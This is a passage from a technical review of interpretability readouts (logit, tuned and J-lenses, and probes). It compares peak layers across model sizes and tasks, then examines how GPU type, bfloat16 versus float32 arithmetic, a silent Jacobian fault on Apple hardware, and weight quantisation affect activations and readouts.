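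This is evidence that something in the model changes at about that depth, but not that earlier layers lack readable concepts. The switch sharpened over roughly layers 21 to 42, so it doesn't mark a single boundary.

Another test compares the depth at which the lens shows a concept with the depth at which the model uses it. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 from the known-answer tests, the J-lens on Claude Opus 4.5 ranked 21 top at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers. To find where each number mattered, Gurnee and colleagues shifted the activation at one layer by the average difference between prompts with another value and prompts with the true one. Replacing 21 changed the answer only at around layer 71, replacing 42 worked at around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only near the end. On this prompt at least, the depths at which the lens ranked each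 number top match an independent measurement.

The depth at which a concept matters can still change with the task. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 sentences that imply something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, which implies France. They asked the model to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the country's J-lens direction at layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but when asked for a different one, the model wrongly gave the implied country about five times as often. Removing the direction at layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say the implied country in either task.

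### Next-token accuracy layer by layer

Balogh ran the logit lens and the tuned lens at every layer of GPT-2 small on 204,800 tokens and measured how often each lens's top token matched the next token in the text.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.0 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% | 6.7 |
| 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% | 6.7 |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 8.2 |
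| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 7.6 |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 6.9 |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.4 |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 2.9 |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 0.0 |

Both curves rise at nearly every step and peak at the last layer, where they match the model's own accuracy. This is expected, because both lenses read out the model's own prediction there. The tuned lens's advantage over the other lens is largest at layer 6, a relative depth of 0.55. This second peak is more informative, but it describes the difference between the two lenses and doesn't show where the model's prediction settles.

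Many papers avoid the trivial peak at the output by reporting the first layer at which a curve crosses a threshold, but the result depends on the threshold. For example, the tuned lens first exceeds 10% accuracy at layer 2 and the logit lens at layer 6, a lead of four layers for the tuned lens. With a threshold of half the final accuracy (19.5%), they cross at layers 7 and 8, a lead of one layer.

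A paper that reports the best rank over all layers will also get a higher score than one that reads a fixed layer, even with the same model and lens. The tuned lens ranked the correct token first at some layer for 47% of tokens, but its accuracy at any single layer never exceeded 39.0%. For about 8% of tokens, it was therefore right at an earlier layer and wrong at the final one.

Balogh's sample is large, so sampling error can't explain the shape of these curves. The study has a single author and covers only one small model and only encyclopedia articles.

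### Two lenses with the same peak on DeepSeek V3

The peak might depend on the lens as well as the measure. Brauer and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek V3, using the task in which the model adds two facts after ten filler dots. They fitted a J-lens on 100 prompts and compared it with the logit lens on the 244 examples the model answered correctly. At each cell, they took the highest-ranked whole number and checked whether it was the first fact, the second fact or the sum.

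Restricting the ranking to whole numbers was important because, through the first two-thirds of the network, this J-lens raises the scores of all number tokens together. A test that looked for any number near the top of the list would find an early signal that doesn't indicate which number the model is representing.

| Hidden value | Best cell for both lenses | Relative depth | Logit lens | J-lens |
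|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fact | Layer 50, at the "Filler:" label | 0.83 | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| Second fact | Layer 51, at one of the dots | 0.85 | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| Sum | Layer 59, at the answer position | 0.98 | 88.5% | 88.1% |

The two lenses peaked in exactly the same cell for all three values. The largest difference in accuracy was the 2 points on the second fact. If the two percentages came from separate samples of 244 examples, the standard error of the difference would be

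`√(0.578 × 0.422 / 244 + 0.598 × 0.402 / 244) = 0.045`

The 95% interval would run from about 7 points in the logit lens's favour to 11 points in the J-lens's favour.

Both lenses read the same examples, though, so a paired test is more appropriate. The percentages correspond to 141 and 146 correct readouts, a difference of five. The evidence for the J-lens would be strongest if it alone succeeded on five examples and the logit lens alone succeeded on none. Two equally good lenses would produce a split at least that uneven with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. If the J-lens alone succeeded on 15 examples and the logit lens alone on 10, the probability would be about 0.42. So the data can't show a difference at the usual 5% level, whichever examples each lens got right.

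The agreement on location is more convincing, but both lenses read the same activations, so a quirk of these 244 examples would move both peaks together. Brauer and colleagues also chose and scored the best cells on the same examples, which slightly inflates all six percentages. The logit lens's peak for the second fact moved four positions along the filler on an FP8 version of the model.

They conclude that the J-lens doesn't reveal the values any earlier. A shared peak alone can't establish this, because one curve can start to rise much earlier than the other and still peak at the same layer. The peaks are also in a part of the network where the two lenses are likely to agree. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses' readouts converge from about layer 62 onward. The J-lens showed intermediate concepts that the logit lens missed, mainly between layers 38 and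 58. If DeepSeek V3 had the same advantage with the J-lens, comparing the best cells late in the network wouldn't show it.

### "Paris" in four models

*JLence* applies the same two lenses to four models of different sizes. The correct answer to its prompt is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. Ranks in the README start at 0, so the top token has rank 0.

| Model | Layers | "Paris" under the J-lens | Logit lens finds "Paris" at |
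|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | Rank 2 to 4 at layers 7 to 13 | About layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Rank 11 to 61 at layers 8 to 10 | About layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 26 | Rank about 89 at layers 7 to 8 | About layer 18 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 42 | Rank 0 by layer 25 | Layer 31 |

The J-lens depths reported for "Paris" are not directly comparable across models, because they don't all correspond to the same rank. The relative depth is 0.26 to 0.30 in the three smaller models and 0.61 in the largest. At the reported depth, "Paris" is at rank 89 in Gemma-2-2b and at the top of the list in Gemma-2-9b.

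The ranks in the table show that how much slower the larger model appears depends on the threshold. If "surfaces" means reaching the top ten, "Paris" surfaces by layer 7 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but is still outside the top ten at layers 8 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the larger model appears slower. If it means reaching the top 100, "Paris" surfaces by layer 7 in the 1.5B model and by layer 8 in the 7B model, and the difference almost disappears.

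The effect is larger in Gemma-2-9b. According to the README, the J-lens puts "Paris" in the top 100 between 12 and 26 layers before the logit lens does, depending on the model. The 26-layer lead must be in Gemma-2-9b, because the logit lens finds "Paris" by about layer 22 in the other three models. In Gemma-2-9b the logit lens ranks "Paris" first at layer 31, so the J-lens must put it in the top 100 by about layer 5, a relative depth of 0.12. The J-lens ranks it first at a relative depth of 0.61. Changing the threshold from top 100 to first therefore moves the result by about half the network's depth, with the same model, lens and prompt.

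An early appearance of "Paris" in the top 100 may not mean much. The prompt names the Eiffel Tower, so "Paris" could score well by association before the model has worked out the country. "Paris" is also the answer, so its appearance could be an early prediction of the output. "France", the unstated intermediate step, ranked first at layer 6 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and between first and third from layer 25 to layer 40 in Gemma-2-9b. One prompt is not enough to estimate an uncertainty interval for any of these layers.

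*JLence* also measures how often each lens's top token matches the model's own. The logit lens matches or beats the J-lens in the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the J-lens does better at some layers of two larger models. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens agrees with the model 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. The blog post that the project set out to reproduce gives nearly the same figures, 10% and 3% at layer 20. In Gemma-2-9b, the J-lens scores 11% to 14% at layers 19 to 26 and the logit lens 6% to 8%, but the logit lens overtakes it in later layers. The README reports no such comparison for Gemma-2-2b and gives no sample sizes or intervals.

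The J-lens's poor results on GPT-2 are consistent with it needing a larger model, but on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it predicts the next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network. The conflict may come partly from the use of different measures. Gurnee and colleagues use KL divergence, which penalises confident errors heavily, while *JLence* counts only whether the top token matches. The crossover is so far an observation about three models, and no one has yet tested it by applying both measures to one model family at several sizes.

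Another result from *JLence* shows that a size trend across two models can fail in a third. *JLence* swapped the J-lens directions for France and China, which made the models give Chinese answers to questions about France. As a control, it made the same swap in a question about Germany. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the control failed, and the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008. In Qwen2.5-7B the control passed, and the probability of "Beijing" was about 0.005. The two Qwen results suggest that the edits become more specific as models grow, but the control failed again in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9b, where the probability of "Beijing" rose to 0.72.

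### Claude models of three sizes

Gurnee and colleagues report that concept swaps succeeded more often in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When a prompt told the model to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, that concept also tended to reach the top of the J-lens more often in the larger models.

These results measure the strength of a readout or an edit but don't locate its peak. For thinking about a category or a sum, a hit at any layer and position counts, so the hit rate can rise with model size even if the concept appears at the same relative depth in every model. Sampling 25 layers in each model should keep deeper models from getting more chances at a hit. The boundaries at layers 38 and 92 apply only to Sonnet 4.5, the paper's default model, and the early readings of "Paris" in *JLence* are a reason to search lower layers in other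 models.

### Probes across model sizes

Probe studies are a better test of whether peaks move with size, because some repeat the same task on many models of one family. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes on 100,000 labels each to separate true from false statements in seven Qwen2.5 models, reading the last token. Like the paper, the table gives the best layer as a share of the number of layers. Its last column shows how much lower the probe's error was at the best layer than at the last layer, on a scale where chance is about 0.5.

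| Model | Layers | Best layer | Share of depth | Layers after it | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 0.67 | 8 | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 10 | 0.085 |
| 3B | 36 | 27 | 0.75 | 9 | 0.056 |
| 7B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 9 | 0.049 |
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 0.65 | 17 | 0.022 |
| 32B | 64 | 45 | 0.70 | 19 | 0.025 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 16 | 0.018 |

In every model, error is near chance at the first layer, falls to a minimum between 64% and 80% of the way through, and then rises again. The number of layers between this minimum and the output ranges from 8 to 19. For this task and model family, relative depth is a reasonable guide to where the readout peaks.

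The peak has a slight tendency to move later in larger models. The rank correlation between model size and the peak's relative depth is 0.57, but with seven models it would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. Without the 72B model, it drops to 0.31. The 1.5B and 7B models allow the most direct comparison because both have 28 layers. The best layer is 18 in one and 19 in the other.

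Size has a clearer effect on how much the choice of layer matters. A poor choice raises error most in small models, at least in absolute terms. Reading the last layer instead of the best one adds 0.084 to the error of the 0.5B model and only 0.018 to that of the 72B model.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) ran a similar sweep for deception on four sizes of Gemma 3, and its best layers look chaotic:

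| Model | Layers | Best layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | 8 | 0.31 |
| 4B | 34 | 33 | 0.97 |
| 12B | 48 | 23 | 0.48 |
| 27B | 62 | 27 | 0.44 |

Between the two smallest models, the peak moves from the first third of the network almost to its end, but across the three largest it moves earlier with size. These shifts don't establish a trend, because the curves are almost flat. Beyond 30% of depth, AUROC stays above 0.996 in all four models, so the best layer beats any other layer in that range by less than 0.004. The paper describes the result as a broad plateau.

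The position of the 1B model's peak also partly reflects which layers were eligible. AUROC exceeded 0.98 within the first 15% to 20% of layers in every model, which is suspiciously early. The paper excludes the first 30% of layers from the choice because the probes may have been detecting differences in the system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation. In the 1B model, which has 26 layers, 30% of depth is 7.8 layers, so its best layer, layer 8, is also the first one allowed.

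### Whether size, family or task moves the peak

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* tested three families on several datasets, so it allows a rough comparison between the effects of family and task. These were its best blocks on the three natural-language datasets:

| Dataset | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 14 | 16 | 19 |
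| HaluEval-QA | 15 | 18 | 25 |
| FEVER | 17 | 15 | 21 |

Qwen had the latest peak on every dataset, which suggests a difference between model families. The peaks also varied by dataset. Qwen's best block moved by six, and the order of Llama's and Mistral's peaks reversed between TruthfulQA and FEVER. The paper describes the curves as smooth, so a difference of two or three blocks may be only noise around a broad maximum. Llama's highest AUROC on TruthfulQA was about 0.914, so a real peak would be easier to detect there than in the deception study, where scores were nearly perfect.

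Model family can affect a lens readout far more than it does here. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often just repeats the input token, so it would be pointless to look for a peak at the same relative depth as in GPT-2.

These results give no good evidence that the peak moves in a regular way with model size. In the best test, which used truth probes on Qwen2.5 models spanning a 144-fold range of sizes, the peak's relative depth varied by only 0.16, with no clear order by size. Within a single model, changing the rank threshold moved the depth at which "Paris" appeared by about three times as much. Task and model family also shift the peak, but it is hard to say by how much because few studies report an uncertainty interval for its location.

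The depth of the peak could still change regularly with model size. Most of the lens results come from one prompt or one model, and the two large probe sweeps use different tasks and different model families. To separate the effects of size, task and family, a study would have to run several tasks on several sizes of at least two families, use the same measure throughout, and compute an interval for every peak by resampling.

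Relative depth is therefore useful only for deciding where to start looking when moving a readout to a new model. The hallucination probes peaked between 40% and 90% of depth, and the truth probes peaked within that range too. For a lens, it makes sense to include earlier layers and to check every early hit against the first layer. If several layers score about equally well on practice prompts, averaging their readouts or choosing one layer in advance is safer than picking the highest scorer.

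## The same weights on different devices and in different number formats

The same model, lens file and prompt can give slightly different readout scores when run on another GPU, in another number format or in a batch with different prompts. Most of these differences are harmless, but a researcher needs to know their normal size to distinguish them from the effects of a bug.

### How finely each format stores a number

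A floating-point number consists of a sign, a power of two and a fraction. If the fraction has m bits, the numbers between 2^e and 2^(e+1) are evenly spaced:

`spacing = 2^(e − m)`

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the fraction bits of the three common formats, which determine these spacings:

| Format | Fraction bits | Spacing from 1 to 2 | From 8 to 16 | From 512 to 1,024 |
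|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.00000095 | 0.00006 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0078 | 0.5 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.0625 | 4 |

Bfloat16 has coarse steps but covers about the same range as float32. Float16 has finer steps, but any value much above 65,504 becomes infinity.

Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream is 1,000 and a layer adds 1. The nearest bfloat16 numbers to 1,001 are 1,000 and 1,004, so the sum rounds back to 1,000. If twelve layers in a row each add 1, the coordinate is still 1,000. In float32 it would reach 1,012, which bfloat16 can also store.

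Some models have a few coordinates far larger than the rest, called massive activations. GPT-2's two extreme dimensions, which misled one attempt to repair its J-lens, are an example. Rounding a coordinate near 1,000 to bfloat16 can change it by up to 2. That is only 0.2% of the coordinate, but it may be more than the entire value of an ordinary one. A lens can then spread the error. If J passes half of the large coordinate to a second coordinate, the second coordinate can be off by up to 1.

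Rounding can also give two tokens in a lens readout the same score, which loses their order. Suppose two tokens score 12.30 and 12.33. The nearest bfloat16 values are 12.25, 12.3125 and 12.375, so both scores round to 12.3125. The program then breaks the tie by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the token with the lower vocabulary index. Float16 would store the scores as about 12.297 and 12.328 and keep their order.

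Ties are especially common further down the list. Bfloat16 has only 128 values from 8 up to 16. If 12,800 tokens score in that range, an average of 100 tokens share each value, and a reported rank in that part of the list can be off by about 100 places. To avoid this, the pipeline has to convert the activation to float32 before the lens multiplication, then do the multiplication, the normalisation and the unembedding in float32. Converting only the final scores doesn't help, because rounding has already removed the differences between them.

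### Why the same input gives different activations

Because a computer rounds after each addition, the order can change the sum. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1.0 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1.0 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.0. In float32 both orders give the same result.

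A language model computes each coordinate as a sum of thousands of products. Several choices affect how a GPU splits these sums into pieces.

**Batch size.** When a GPU program, or kernel, processes more prompts at once, it may split a sum into pieces of a different size and add them in a different order (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). On a shared server, the batch size depends on what other users are sending. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, identifies this as the main reason servers give varying answers.

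A typical forward pass usually contains "not a single atomic add", according to the post as Willison quotes it, so repeating the same batch on the same machine often gives identical activations. In an atomic add, parallel threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish. The post rejects the popular explanation that blames these operations for varying results.

Computing a J-lens also needs backward passes, where atomic adds are more of a concern than in forward passes. A pipeline whose readouts repeat exactly may therefore still produce a slightly different lens each time it runs the fit. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes a backward pass that avoids atomic adds by giving each processor its own buffer and adding up the buffers in a fixed order. PyTorch's deterministic mode replaces nondeterministic operations or raises an error if it has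 no replacement, but it guarantees repeatable results only within one PyTorch release on one platform.

**GPU type.** Software libraries choose different kernels for different GPUs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares the fastest kernel settings found by the same automatic search on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The search chose the same settings on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one device changed the result for one shape, because some settings were almost equally fast.

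**Reduced-precision matrix modes.** Modern Nvidia GPUs have matrix-multiplication units called tensor cores, whose internal rounding differs between GPU generations. Tensor cores can also process float32 matrices in a mode called TF32, which first rounds the inputs to 10 fraction bits. A program that reports float32 throughout may therefore be multiplying inputs no more precise than float16. Cooper and colleagues warn that PyTorch's TF32 setting doesn't affect kernels written in Triton, a separate GPU programming language, so those kernels need their own setting.

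**Attention kernels and model type.** Different implementations of attention add up the same terms in different orders, and splitting a model across several GPUs has a similar effect. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their subnetworks, and Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that the other prompts in a batch can affect which subnetworks a token uses. The resulting change in the activation can be much larger than a rounding error.

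### Effects on generated text

Small differences can produce entirely different text, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next. Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on the open model Qwen3-235B, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs. Chugh reports in *Batch-Invariant Kernels* that all the outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens.

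Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.7 in float16 and zero in float32. The set has only 30 problems, so one answer changes accuracy by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, over 90% of the outputs differed between configurations in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32, but the standard deviation of bfloat16 accuracy was only about 1 point.

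Float16 was usually more stable than bfloat16, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was an exception on the 30 problems, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points in float16 and 4.6 in bfloat16.

Most of these changes start at a near tie. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap in the first run is

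`ln(49.75 / 43.91) ≈ 0.125 nats`

which is exactly one bfloat16 step for scores between 16 and 32. A single rounding step could therefore account for the change. Cooper and colleagues also found a median gap of 0.125 nats at the positions where bfloat16 runs first diverged.

Cooper and colleagues measured both how close the top two tokens usually are and how much the gap between them differs from one GPU to another. If g_A and g_B are the gaps on two GPUs at the same position, the shift is

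`Δ = g_A − g_B`

The comparison included only positions before the two outputs diverged, so both GPUs had processed identical tokens. The median shift in bfloat16 was 0.063 nats, about one rounding step for scores between 8 and 16. When the model kept its weights in bfloat16 but did all its arithmetic in float32, the median fell to between 0.00002 and 0.00004 nats.

Near ties are uncommon but not rare. For small x, the share of positions with a gap below x is about 0.06x to 0.17x, depending on the model. Only half of the shifts go in the direction that reverses the order, so a typical bfloat16 shift changes the top token with a probability of roughly

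`½ × 0.06 × 0.063 ≈ 0.002` to `½ × 0.17 × 0.063 ≈ 0.005`

Even at the lower rate, a 500-token answer has a 63% chance (1 − 0.998^500) of diverging somewhere. This calculation uses the median shift, while Cooper and colleagues use the whole distribution. Their predicted divergence rates were typically about 1.5 times the measured ones. In bfloat16, 31% to 100% of answers differed on at least one pair of GPUs, depending on the model and the task. With float32 arithmetic, at most 0.51% did.

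Differences in generated text therefore greatly overstate how much a readout varies for a fixed input. If the top token changes at 0.2% of positions, comparing 500 fixed positions would show about one change, while most freely generated answers would differ.

### Effects on activations for a fixed input

The shifts that Cooper and colleagues measured apply to the logit lens only at the last layer, where it reproduces the model's own logits. The gap between its top two tokens therefore shifts by the same amount there. At earlier layers, rounding errors have passed through less of the network, so the shifts should be smaller. But a middle-layer readout may have more near ties, so it is unclear whether its top token would change more or less often.

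Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compared activations directly to check whether a company is serving customers the model it claims to serve. One GPU generated text in bfloat16, and a second run processed the same tokens. They compared the 128 largest coordinates of the last hidden layer between the two runs. The table shows the worst cases over thousands of comparisons on three models. The last column gives differences in bfloat16 steps, only for coordinates whose exponents matched.

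| Generated on | Processed again on | Coordinates with a different power of two | Average difference in the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | A100 | 16 of 128 | 5.1 steps |
| A100 | RTX 4090 | 18 of 128 | 4.7 steps |
| RTX 4090 | A100 | 16 of 128 | 6.3 steps |
| RTX 4090 | RTX 4090 | 20 of 128 | 4.0 steps |

Using a different GPU or attention kernel added little to the disagreement. The two runs differed even on the same type of GPU, probably because the first generated one token at a time while the second processed the whole text at once. The worst case, 28 mismatches, occurred when both runs used the same kernel, FlashAttention 2. A researcher who reads activations during generation and later recomputes them from the saved text should therefore expect differences, even on the same machine.

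An average difference of 6.3 steps is 2.5% to 5% of the value, because a bfloat16 step is between 1/256 and 1/128 of the value. Rounding once causes an error of at most about 0.4%. A readout based on a small difference between large coordinates could change noticeably, but these are worst cases, and a typical readout should vary much less.

Smaller coordinates are less stable in relative terms. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ong and colleagues compared the activations of the 2,048th generated token on 2,000 prompts. The power of two matched between runs in 99.2% of cases for the 64 largest coordinates and in 91.5% for all 4,096. In about 0.2% of cases, the difference was extreme. Ong and colleagues attribute this to cancellation, which can leave a coordinate at exactly zero in one run but not in the other. Large coordinates can therefore agree well in relative terms and still have the largest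 absolute errors.

These differences are much smaller when both runs use float32. The average difference in the fraction was then at most 180 float32 steps, compared with at least 27,892 steps (about 155 times as many) when the first run used bfloat16 and the second float32.

The software library can matter more than the GPU. Karvonen and colleagues ran three models on A100 and H200 GPUs and with two libraries, vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, switching from vLLM to Hugging Face's library changed the token scores about as much as storing the model's attention data in 8 bits. They judged this change too large to count as ordinary noise. This matters for lenses because researchers often fit them with Hugging Face's library, while companies run the same models with faster ones.

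Tests of a single operation can understate the problem. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) multiplied random inputs by random matrices, both one at a time and in batches of 16, and the top output never changed in 10,000 trials. But a language model performs hundreds of such multiplications in sequence, so errors can build up, and its top tokens are sometimes nearly tied. The same paper found that rounding errors in different outputs are correlated, so they may not cancel out when a probe adds up many coordinates.

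None of these studies applied a probe or a J-lens to the activations. There appear to be no direct measurements of how probe scores, middle-layer lens rankings or peak layers vary between GPUs, or between bfloat16 and float32. The results above suggest that most readouts will survive such a change, but a researcher who depends on a particular readout needs to test it.

### A silent fault on Apple hardware

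MPS is the part of PyTorch that runs models on Apple's GPUs. The *JLence* README warns that two PyTorch functions for computing Jacobians, jacrev and vmap, carry a "silent-zero risk" on MPS: they may return zeros instead of derivatives without raising an error. The project avoids both functions on MPS and runs one backward pass at a time. The README calls the bug documented but doesn't link to a PyTorch bug report or show an affected output, so it is unclear which PyTorch versions have the bug and how often it occurs. *JLence* uses PyTorch 2.5.1.

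A lens file with missing derivatives would still have the right shape and contain valid numbers, so it would load normally. How its readouts look depends on which derivatives are missing:

- If J is entirely zero, J h is zero for every activation. In a model whose normalisation only rescales, every token then gets the same score, and the same arbitrary tokens come first everywhere. In GPT-2, only the fixed bias towards common tokens would remain, and the list could look like the output of a weak but working lens.
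- If the fault affects only some prompts, their zeros shrink the average. When 40 of 100 prompts return zeros, J is 0.6 times the average over the other 60. Normalisation removes that factor, so the readout looks normal even though the fit used fewer prompts than its author thinks.
- If the fault removes only the derivatives of what the layers add, J becomes the identity. This follows from the structure of the residual stream: each layer computes h + F(h), whose derivative is I + F′(h), and setting F′ to zero leaves I. The file would then contain a logit lens labelled as a J-lens. Its late layers would give sensible words, and a small advantage over the logit lens would simply be absent.

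It is unclear from the README whether the last two cases occur, but both are easy to test for. The researcher can save the matrices for a few individual prompts, check them for rows of zeros, and measure how far J is from the identity (or a multiple of it) at every layer. To detect the third case, which the check at the target layer misses, the researcher can run a finite-difference check or recompute a few rows of J on the CPU and compare them with the originals.

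### How to compare readouts across devices and formats

The comparison should start from saved token IDs rather than text, because a chat template can change the prompt between runs. Cooper and colleagues found that the Llama 3.2 template inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the two GPUs received different prompts, and up to 37.6% of outputs differed for that reason alone. Each system should also process the prompts one at a time, without padding, and the readouts should use the same token positions.

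The reference run should use float32 arithmetic with TF32 switched off. Converting bfloat16 weights to float32 doesn't change their values, so both runs still use the same model, whereas converting float32 weights to bfloat16 would mix the effect of rounding the weights with the effect of lower-precision arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues note that float32 doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. *JLence* needed about 34 GB for Gemma-2-9b. If that is too much, the researcher can store the weights in bfloat16 and convert each matrix to float32 just before using it, as Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast method does.

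The next step is to compare activations at every layer. If h is the activation under test and r the reference, two useful measures are

`relative error = ‖h − r‖ / ‖r‖`

`cosine similarity = (h · r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)`

Massive activations can make both measures look too good. Suppose that a vector has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1 or −1. If the large coordinate is correct and every other coordinate has the wrong sign, the cosine similarity is

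`(1,000,000 − 4,095) / (1,000,000 + 4,095) ≈ 0.992`

The researcher should therefore also compute both measures without the few largest coordinates. The layer where the error first jumps is a good place to look for a bug.

The readouts need separate measures. For a lens, top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that both runs have in common, so two runs that share eight of their top ten tokens have an overlap of 0.8. Rank correlation, with tied tokens given their average rank, measures how similarly the two runs order the tokens. It is best to compute it over the tokens in either run's top 50 or so, because the order of the many thousands below them rarely matters. For a probe, the measures are the change in its score and the share of its predicted labels that change.

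To compare the peak layers of two runs, a researcher can resample the prompts many times, using the same sample for both runs, and record the difference between the two peak layers each time. If the confidence interval for that difference includes zero, the data don't show that the peak has moved.

All these measures need a tolerance, which should come from repeated runs that differ only in ways that ought to be harmless. The runs should vary the batch size, the attention kernel and, if possible, the GPU, because repeating an identical batch on one machine may give a difference of exactly zero, and with a tolerance of zero every comparison would fail. With 200 prompts and five variations, the researcher gets 1,000 shifts in the gap between the top two tokens at each layer and could use their 99th percentile as the tolerance.

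Karvonen and colleagues set their thresholds similarly, by pooling runs from several acceptable configurations. When the pool for Qwen3-30B-A3B included different GPUs, their standard test could not reliably detect the smallest errors they had introduced, but it could when both sides of the comparison used the same GPU type and software. A tolerance should therefore cover only the variation that will occur in the pipeline.

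A changed top token matters only if the gap in the reference run exceeds this tolerance. Suppose the tolerance at some layer is 0.15 nats, and "Italy" scores 0.03 nats above "Rome" in the reference run but below it on another GPU. The change is within the noise, and the readout should count as a tie in both runs. If the reference gap were 0.8 nats, rounding would be an unlikely explanation. The same rule works for a probe if the gap is replaced by the distance between the probe's score and its decision threshold.

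If a change exceeds the tolerance, the researcher can find its cause by saving the activations from both systems and decoding them on one machine in float32. If the readouts still differ, the difference arose in the model's forward pass. If they match, it came from the lens calculation, and a likely cause is code that multiplies by J or the unembedding in bfloat16.

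## Whether a readout survives quantised weights

Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and usually runs faster. It changes the weights themselves, whereas switching GPUs changes only the arithmetic. The quantised model is slightly different, so its activations differ from the original's even when the arithmetic is exact.

### How quantisation rounds a weight

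The simplest method is round-to-nearest. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, gives each output of a weight matrix, which corresponds to one row of weights, its own scale factor s. With b bits, a weight w becomes

`ŵ = s · round(w / s)`, where `s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)`

The divisor is 7 for 4 bits and 127 for 8 bits, so in a row whose largest weight is 0.70, s is 0.10 with 4 bits and about 0.0055 with 8 bits.

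| Original weight | 4-bit integer | 4-bit weight | 8-bit integer | 8-bit weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 127 | 0.700 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.30 | −60 | −0.331 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 22 | 0.121 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 7 | 0.039 |

If every input is 1, the row's output is 0.53 with the original weights, 0.529 with 8 bits and 0.50 with 4 bits. A single large weight makes the rounding error much larger. If the first weight were 7.0, the 4-bit step would be 1.0 and the other three weights would all round to zero. Most 4-bit methods limit this effect by giving each small group of weights its own scale factor.

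| Format | Values it can store | Weights that usually share a scale factor |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | Evenly spaced integers from about −127 to 127 | A whole row |
| FP8 | Floating-point numbers, most often with 3 fraction bits | A block or a whole matrix |
| NVFP4 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign | 16 |
| NF4 | 16 unevenly spaced levels, chosen for normally distributed weights | 64 |
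| 4-bit AWQ | 16 evenly spaced integers | 128 |

AWQ is both a method and a format. The method runs sample text through the model to find which inputs tend to be large, then scales up the weights that multiply those inputs before rounding, to protect those weights.

A label such as "4-bit" isn't enough to tell which parts of a model are quantised. Brauer and colleagues used 4-bit versions of two models. In DeepSeek V3, one attention matrix stayed at 16 bits. In Kimi K2, only the routed experts (subnetworks that each process only some of the tokens) had 4-bit weights, while the attention layers and the unembedding stayed at 16. Some systems also round the activations, which may not be clear from the label either.

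### The error grows slowly through the layers

Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, ran the 64-layer model Qwen3-32B on the same text with its original weights and with NVFP4 weights, and compared the residual streams layer by layer. Each quantised matrix was very close to its original, with a cosine similarity of about 0.996. By the last layer, the difference between the two residual streams was about 15% of the original vector's length. (The paper also gives a figure of about 24.5%, averaged over three datasets.)

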